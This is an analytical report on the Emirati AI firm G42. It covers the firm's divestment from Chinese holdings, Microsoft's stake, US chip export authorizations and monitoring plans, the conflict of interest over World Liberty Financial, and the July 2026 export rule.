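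In its statement, G42 wrote that in advanced technologies it had followed a strategy since 2022 "not to engage with Chinese companies". But in March 2023 its 42XFund joined a $300 million funding round for JD.com's industrial supplies business, according to the Financial Times' *Abu Dhabi AI group G42 sells its China stakes to appease US*. That same month G42 partnered with BGI again on the Emirati genome program, as Clemmensen, Redlich and Rumley (2024) noted in an analysis for the Washington Institute, a think tank on Middle East policy. G42 might answer that an online seller of industrial supplies is not an advanced technology company, but that would be harder to argue about BGI, a genomics company.

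The Commerce Department did not respond to The Washington Times (2024) when the letter came out, and no reply to Gallagher is publicly known. BIS did not put G42 on the Entity List, probably because of the secret understanding. Bartenstein and colleagues reported that people in the State Department and elsewhere had warned that blacklisting G42 would be catastrophic for relations with the Emirates. In March 2024 Raimondo went there to discuss the company's progress in leaving China.

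The letter's effect is debatable. The committee later pointed out that G42 had announced its break with some Chinese partners "following the Select Committee's inquiry". The Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington (AGSIW) judged in an analysis that the letter had "almost certainly focused the attention" of the Emiratis. The letter may well have hastened the disposal of the Chinese shares, which G42 announced a month later. But it cannot have caused the promise about hardware or the understanding with BIS, because both came before it.

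### What happened to the Chinese investments

In February 2024 the 42XFund told the Financial Times that it had "divested from all its investments in China". It would not discuss individual holdings, but two people with knowledge of the matter said it had sold its ByteDance shares. Gallagher welcomed the news on February 10. Two days later Peng Xiao told Bloomberg that all of G42's earlier investments in China "are already divested" and that the group therefore no longer needed a physical presence there.

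Neither he nor the fund named a buyer. In July, Bloomberg reported that Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, had taken over management of the 42XFund, citing people familiar with the matter. Bloomberg said the fund had stakes in units of ByteDance and JD.com. A G42 subsidiary had managed the fund until then, according to EnterpriseAM's *G42’s China-focused fund is now run by Lunate*.

Lunate and G42 have the same ultimate owner. Lunate is a unit of Sheikh Tahnoon's International Holding Company, and Royal Group, G42's parent, owns most of that company. Lunate opened on January 1, 2024, and within six months it managed $105 billion, according to The Circuit's *Lunate’s $105 billion in assets make it an overnight MENA powerhouse*. Mohamed Alsuwaidi, one of its leaders, has called it an "independent asset management business", in an article that the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reposted. Its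 partners may well choose their own investments, even though the firm shares an owner with G42.

Exactly what moved is less clear, because Bloomberg reported a change of manager but no date, price or transfer of legal ownership. If the fund had sold its Chinese shares by February, as the Financial Times reported, then Bloomberg's description of its holdings in July was out of date. If the fund still had the shares, its February statement was false. Peng Xiao's claim could still have been true in a narrow sense if G42 had given up its interest in the fund, because the shares would then have left G42 but stayed with its controlling shareholder.

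G42 could have cleared this up by naming the buyer, but its spokesman referred Bloomberg to the 42XFund, which did not respond. Lunate declined to comment. It is also unclear whether the arrangement broke the understanding with BIS, because it was not known what G42 had promised to do with its Chinese assets. Bloomberg wrote that the move raised questions about "the spirit" of the deal. That seems fair, although the practical danger was small because shares in ByteDance do not give anyone in China access to American chips.

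The Huawei equipment mattered more for that purpose, and the 2024 evidence about it also consists mostly of statements. In April G42's spokesman said the company was still moving away from Chinese equipment and services "in a verifiable way". One person familiar with the talks told Bartenstein and colleagues that removing Chinese technology had cost G42 a considerable amount. Neither G42 nor the US government published an inspection that year, and the $150 million figure for the discarded equipment did not appear until 2026. The promise also covered only G42. Clemmensen and colleagues found that other Emirati organizations kept signing agreements with Huawei, including one in February 2024.

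### Microsoft's investment

On April 15, 2024, Microsoft (2024) announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board, and G42 would move its data platform and other important systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Smith told Bloomberg that Microsoft had received "strong encouragement from the US government". Raimondo explained the policy to The New York Times in terms close to Peng Xiao's: "you cannot be both in China's camp and our camp" (quoted in GZERO Media).

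Microsoft and G42 also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, a misleading name for an agreement between two companies. They had consulted both governments and owed them security assurances, but the United States and the Emirates had no direct agreement on transfers of sensitive technology, as Nellis (2024) reported for Reuters in *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key U.S. chips and AI technology abroad*.

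Microsoft did not publish the agreement, but its executives described parts of it to Nellis. G42 had to check who was using Microsoft's technology and stop Chinese firms from training AI models with it. If G42 broke the rules, Microsoft could impose financial penalties and enforce them through arbitration in London, which would let it seize G42's assets in many countries without going through Emirati courts. But Microsoft, which had $1.5 billion invested in G42, would decide when to penalize it.

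Congress was more worried about the agreement's second phase, which could include exports of advanced chips and model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it responds. Anyone who copies them can run the model without repeating the training. Smith acknowledged that nobody could yet keep weights encrypted while they were in use. One alternative was a "vault within a vault", a physically separate part of a data center with restricted access. At the time, no US regulation restricted exports of AI models, though chips sent to the Emirates needed a license.

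Raimondo said on the day of the announcement that the deal did not authorize transfers of AI models or chips. Staff in Congress then learned that the companies were already discussing chips, according to Politico's *Commerce-backed deal with Emirati AI giant sets off alarm bells in Congress* (2024). Her statement was accurate for the first phase but left out where the deal was heading. A Republican staffer also complained that Commerce called the deal purely commercial while Microsoft called it Raimondo's "brainchild". Commerce replied that its authority over the deal was limited to export controls.

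Opinion did not divide strictly by party or by attitude to China. Ritchie Torres, a Democrat on the China committee, had "complete confidence" in the administration's checks. Mark Warner, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, supported such deals if they protected American intellectual property, while his Republican colleague Marco Rubio had "serious concerns".

The White House defended the deal in June, when Tarun Chhabra, a technology adviser there, called it a "positive development" because it replaced Huawei with Microsoft (Lim, 2024, *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment*). This is a reasonable argument for the first phase, in which G42 gave up Chinese equipment and received no controlled chips. It offers little evidence on whether G42 would protect such chips if it got them later.

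### The request for an intelligence assessment

Gallagher left Congress in 2024, and John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, took over the committee. On July 10 Moolenaar and Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote to Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser. They asked the National Intelligence Council, which prepares joint assessments for the US intelligence agencies, to examine G42's ties to the Chinese Communist Party and military. They also wanted the council to assess the risk that American technology would reach China through the Microsoft partnership, and to do all this before G42 received any technology.

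In the letter, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2024), the two chairmen wrote that G42 and its affiliates still had "active ties" to Chinese-linked entities, some of which were working to evade US sanctions and export controls. If true, this would seriously undermine G42's account of its exit, but the chairmen named no entity and cited no source for it. They also mentioned a trip to Beijing by the Emirati president, who had reportedly discussed cooperation on AI. They dated the trip to "earlier this month", although their footnote cites a Chinese report dated May 30.

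A National Security Council spokesperson answered that the administration was in regular contact with Congress but did not commit to an assessment. Al Otaiba, the ambassador, said the two countries had made "substantial progress" on protecting technology. Bloomberg reported that some Pentagon officials doubted G42 would break with China completely.

Staff from the China committee had planned to meet G42 and Emirati officials during a trip to the region on July 16–19. A committee spokesperson told Alexandra Alper (2024) of Reuters that Al Otaiba had "personally intervened" to stop the meetings and cited the letter. The Emirati embassy blamed a "miscommunication" and said it had learned of the visit only shortly beforehand. G42 lost a chance to answer its critics in person, and the spokesperson said the committee now had "even more concerns".

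It is not publicly known whether the National Intelligence Council wrote the assessment, which would probably have been classified. The partnership went ahead regardless. In September 2024 the US government approved a license to export advanced AI chips to a data center in the Emirates, according to a source cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2024), which first reported the approval in December.

Microsoft, not G42, was to operate the site. The license required Microsoft to keep out people on the Entity List and personnel from countries under a US arms embargo. For China, the restriction covered anyone physically in the country and anyone working for its government or for an organization headquartered there. The license also banned using the chips to train models for people from those countries. That condition addressed diversion over the internet, which counting the chips would not detect.

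Axios (2025) reported that Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, still had serious concerns in January 2025. But they also saw foreign demand for American technology as "an opportunity to pry both companies and countries out of Beijing's orbit", and they wanted Washington to take it.

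## New allegations and US approval for advanced chips, 2025–2026

Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025 with a policy of selling more American AI technology abroad. G42 benefited first as an investor in an American company and much later as a buyer of advanced chips.

The first approval concerned Cerebras, G42's supercomputer partner. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which screens investments for security risks, was reviewing G42's stake in the company, and Reuters reported that the delayed review would probably postpone Cerebras's stock market debut. The investment committee cleared the stake on March 31, 2025, according to *American National Security for Sale*, a 2026 report by the Senate Banking Committee's Democratic staff. The clearance let G42 own part of an American chip company but did not authorize any exports to Abu Dhabi.

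In May Trump visited Abu Dhabi, and the two governments announced a preliminary agreement on chips. It would let the Emirates import 500,000 of the most advanced chips each year until 2027, according to people familiar with the negotiations cited in Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025). G42 would get 100,000 of them a year, and American companies building data centers in the country would get the rest. The plan also included a 5-gigawatt AI campus, with about 17 times the capacity Khazna had projected for its twelve sites.

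The agreement did not replace export licenses. That same month, the Commerce Department announced it would drop the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation that would have capped the number of chips exported to the Emirates. But the law firm Covington explained that an older license requirement still covered the country.

The first licenses, in October 2025, went only to American companies such as Oracle. A G42 spokesperson responded that the company had "gold-standard" security and could safely own such chips as well as house them, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. The Wall Street Journal had reported that some US officials wanted to end G42's direct access.

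### The missile report

On October 25, 2025, the Financial Times published a more serious allegation than any in the House committee's letter. US intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 had provided technology to China, which used it to extend the range of air-to-air missiles. The number of sources varied with the claim:

- Six people familiar with the intelligence supported the general account, according to India.com's *India’s close Muslim friend provided China with military technology used by Pakistan*.
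- Two people said the technology had gone to Huawei.
- Two said that China had used it in the PL-15 and PL-17 missiles.
- Two said it included software to optimize the missiles' flight, according to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*.

It is unclear whether the same two people made the last three claims. Six is a large number of sources for a story about secret intelligence, but they may all have relied on the same few reports. Their agreement is good evidence that the intelligence existed but weaker evidence that it was accurate.

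US officials disagreed about whether G42 knew that its technology would help the Chinese military, and about whether to cooperate more closely with the Emirates on condition that it stopped working with China. "Intel was flashing red," one former official said, according to The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech* (2025). Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, reportedly warned senior Emiratis that it was "one strike and you're out". G42 rejected the claims as "false and defamatory allegations" from sources "with questionable motive and intent".

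The Senate Democratic staff later wrote that G42 had reportedly provided "U.S. technology" for the missiles. Their only source was the Financial Times article, whose headline refers to "UAE technology". Middle East Eye also described the technology as G42's and noted that the Emirates may not have broken any laws. The public evidence does not support the staff's wording. American technology could have made this a case of diversion, but software that G42 had developed itself might have fallen outside US export rules.

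An analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, called G42's involvement "unconfirmed" but wanted the government to consider suspending technology transfers to the Emirates. FDD's *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025) also recommended a deeper intelligence review. A review makes more sense than an immediate suspension, because the alleged transfer happened before G42 promised to leave China. Inspections of American chips would not resolve the allegation, because they cannot detect a company sharing its own software.

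### The November authorization and the monitoring plan

On November 19, 2025, less than four weeks after the article, the Commerce Department authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. This was about a third of the yearly share that the May plan had reportedly set aside for G42. The department gave the Saudi company Humain the same allowance. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements, which the department did not publish in detail.

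GulfTech News (2025) reported that G42 welcomed the decision as a "pivotal transition from planning to deployment". In January 2026 Peng Xiao said the first deliveries would power the initial 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, a planned 1-gigawatt computing cluster on the new campus, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. OpenAI is a partner in the project.

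G42 announced a compliance plan, the Assurance Compute Framework, on February 23, 2026. The plan was part of Pax Silica, a State Department effort to secure the AI supply chain. At a House hearing that month, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture", a shared system for watching how its data centers are used. He said it could give American policymakers "total transparency and assurance" that nobody was misusing G42's computers, according to an article that MEXC reposted.

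The pilot was to combine cryptographic tracking with real-time checks, according to Citizen Portal's summary of the hearing. Cryptographic tracking generally lets a device prove its identity with a secret key, which makes it harder to report a missing chip as present. Checks on users address remote use, but they depend on how well the operator knows its customers, because a Chinese company could rent computing power through a firm registered elsewhere.

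After a meeting of the two governments on March 26, the State Department announced that G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the common operating picture, so TNW's report that G42 had built the monitoring into its data centers by February seems premature. G42's Regulated Technology Environment, its controlled setting for American technology, was "already operational", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The State Department tied continued chip access to "demonstrable security compliance".

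The Senate staff objected that G42 could use its framework to set standards that suited its own purchases. The concern is reasonable because G42 is helping to design the system that monitors it, but it is less serious if American officials can see the data directly.

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, dismissed concerns about Emirati data centers serving China as "bogus". According to The National (2026), he argued that Iran, which was attacking the Emirates at the time, would not be bombing data centers that served China. The attacks may show which side Iran thought the Emirates was on, but they are not evidence of who was using G42's computers.

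### K2 Think and Alibaba's Qwen

In September 2025 G42 and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released K2 Think, a language model for mathematics, science and programming. As reported, it used Chinese technology. Its developers disclosed in their technical report that they had started with Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it further in reasoning. It has 32 billion parameters and runs on Cerebras hardware.

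Alibaba had published Qwen's weights for anyone to download, so a developer can train the model further and run the result without contacting Alibaba. This does not give Alibaba the developer's data or access to the developer's chips. The technology moves from China to the Emirates, while US officials were worried about transfers in the other direction.

K2 Think's developers also published the model's weights, so anyone, including Chinese companies, can learn from the improvements. This differs from the alleged transfer to Huawei, in which one company privately supplied another.

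Using Qwen still creates some dependence on China. A model may inherit biases or hidden flaws from the one it was built on, and its developers would need another base model if Alibaba stopped releasing weights. The use of Qwen is also somewhat at odds with Peng Xiao's remark in December 2023 that Chinese companies were not leaders in AI. But K2 Think is not evidence that G42 broke its promise to remove Chinese hardware, and it does not show that G42 gave China anything secret.

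### World Liberty Financial

The 2025 approvals became more controversial in January 2026, when The Wall Street Journal revealed that Sheikh Tahnoon had bought into World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company. Trump and his sons had launched the company in September 2024 with Steve Witkoff, who soon became Trump's Middle East envoy, and Witkoff's sons.

On January 16, 2025, four days before Trump's inauguration, a company linked to the sheikh agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty. Trump family entities reportedly received at least $187 million up front, and the Witkoff family at least $31 million. Peng Xiao and G42's general counsel, Martin Edelman, then joined World Liberty's board, according to Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee. Another G42 executive, Fiacc Larkin, became its chief strategic adviser while keeping his job at G42.

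A second deal involved MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor that the Senate staff describe as under Sheikh Tahnoon's control. In May 2025 World Liberty announced that MGX would invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using World Liberty's stablecoin, USD1, a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar. The issuer of a stablecoin holds money to back the tokens and can earn interest on it. Bloomberg calculated that a 4 percent return would yield $80 million a year, about $30 million of which would go to the Trump family.

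The Senate staff listed ten decisions made after the World Liberty investment that benefited the Emirates, including the Cerebras clearance, the May chip plan and the November authorization. They argued that the sequence raised the possibility of an "unprecedented 'pay to play' scheme". They did not produce a message or witness linking the investment to a decision about chips.

The White House replied that Trump's assets are in a trust managed by his children and that he has no conflict of interest. World Liberty said neither Trump nor Witkoff took part in the deal with the sheikh. At the February hearing, Helberg rejected the suggestion of a trade, saying it was based on the assumption that the Emirates had obtained technology they could not otherwise have had. He said the United States wanted to export AI chips anyway, TNW reported.

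The timing gives some support to both sides. Sheikh Tahnoon bought his stake just before the inauguration of a president who could help his company, and G42 received direct authorization ten months later. But Humain received the same allowance as G42, and the first licenses in October left G42 out, which a simple exchange of money for chips would not explain. There was a conflict of interest whether or not such an exchange took place, because the president's family was in business with G42's chairman, and G42's chief executive sat on the board of their company while the president's administration was deciding what G42 could buy.

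### The rule of July 2026

By the summer of 2026, Iranian drones and missiles were making it dangerous to build data centers in the Emirates, and disputes within the Trump administration had stalled chip exports, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*. Sheikh Tahnoon had approached the White House directly after the war with Iran began, The Wall Street Journal reported.

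BIS then moved the United Arab Emirates into Country Group A:5 under US export law, alongside many European countries, Japan and South Korea. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, took effect on July 10 and appeared in the Federal Register four days later. BIS cited close military and commercial ties, including Emirati help in Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran.

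Most members of this group can receive advanced chips without a license. BIS kept the license requirement for the Emirates but exempted approved recipients. It also let some of them use License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which covers certain military items, satellites and other sensitive goods.

| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips without a license | Other sensitive goods under STA | Expiry |
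|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None stated |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | Yes | Yes | None stated |
| MGX | No, but BIS intends to review license applications favorably | No | Not applicable |

G42's entry includes its cloud subsidiary, G42 Cloud Technology. The rule sets no limit on the number of chips, unlike the November authorization. Covington noted that exporters would still need a license if they were supplying a company headquartered in China, or if they knew that a Chinese customer would use the chips to train AI for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

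The exemption applies only when "the ultimate consignee and all end users" have approval. BIS refers to existing definitions of these terms but does not explain how they apply to a cloud service. If every customer renting G42's chips counts as an end user, G42 can serve few outsiders under the exemption. If only G42 counts, much of the protection against remote use depends on the other restrictions and on G42's own checks.

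BIS wrote in its introduction that if G42 and Core42 "fail to become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, they must apply to keep their approval. But it did not define "U.S. companies", which could refer to where a company is registered, where it has its headquarters or who owns most of its shares. BIS used a different term, "U.S.-headquartered", for the eight American firms.

The regulation itself contains no exception for a change to US nationality. According to a note below G42's entry, the approval expires automatically on that date "absent subsequent notice by BIS". Covington reads the two passages together to mean that a change of nationality would prevent the expiry. BIS probably intended that, but under the note's wording it would still have to issue a notice to keep the approval in force.

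If G42 stays Emirati, it can request an advisory opinion from BIS. The commerce secretary would consult the secretary of state and the national security adviser and decide within 30 days. BIS would consider US security and foreign policy, G42's ability to comply, and its record.

On July 19, The Wall Street Journal described the work of Jonny Gannon, the CIA officer sent to assess G42 in 2023. Peng Xiao had promised that Americans could visit G42's data centers and speak to its employees. According to Nasha Niva, when intelligence contradicted his assurances, Gannon told him or the Emirati authorities, and the problems soon disappeared. G42 therefore corrected problems under pressure, but some of Peng Xiao's assurances had been wrong when he gave them.

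Yousef Al Otaiba, the Emirati ambassador, welcomed the rule and called the Emirates "one of the most steadfast US allies" in Al Otaiba (2026), *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba*. According to Combs (2026), *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, Talal Al Kaissi, by then chief executive of Core42, argued that the change would strengthen AI security and disputed "inaccurate" commentary.

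Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the rule and its risks to national security, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Others pointed out that the head of BIS had said its enforcement staff was too small, according to The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026). The rule made the shortage more important because BIS would no longer examine each sale of chips to G42 in advance.

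### Talks about American owners

In mid-July The Wall Street Journal reported that G42 might sell some shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). In early September Bloomberg reported exploratory talks between G42 and potential investors about raising billions of dollars, according to Al Bayan's *«جي 42» تدرس جمع مليارات الدولارات* (2026).

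On September 4, Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had discussed selling a majority stake to American companies, citing people familiar with the matter. Another option was to set up a new company in the United States. G42 had made no final decision, and a representative told Bloomberg that it did not comment on "confidential discussions or potential transactions", according to TNW. G42 had announced no such sale or restructuring by early December 2026.

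G42 already has American minority shareholders, but selling a majority stake would normally end Sheikh Tahnoon's control. Registering a new company in the United States could instead leave the same people in charge, and the company might still meet the rule's condition because BIS has not defined that condition.

TNW overstated the effect of American ownership in arguing that it would turn a temporary license into a "property right". BIS can amend its list of approved recipients regardless of who owns G42, and even the eight American companies depend on that list. American owners would, however, be easier for US courts and regulators to reach.

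### Peng Xiao's case for open models and AI exports

In June 2024, at Sheikh Tahnoon's estate in McLean, Virginia, Peng Xiao gave American officials a private presentation on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Nasha Niva reported that he warned them DeepSeek's work could soon threaten American leadership unless the United States cooperated with G42. Some officials dismissed the warning, but seven months later DeepSeek released a model that shocked Silicon Valley. Peng Xiao was right about DeepSeek's progress, but that did not prove the United States needed G42 to compete with it.

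He now argues publicly for models that anyone can download. When G42 joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia started, in July 2026, he said that "frontier open models are essential" (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*). Both companies have a commercial interest in this view because customers need computers to run open models. Nvidia sells the chips, and G42 rents out the computing power.

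In October 2026 The National reported that Xiao envisioned the UAE exporting AI services. Foreign customers could then use chips in Abu Dhabi without importing any. G42 will have to check more customers as that business grows.
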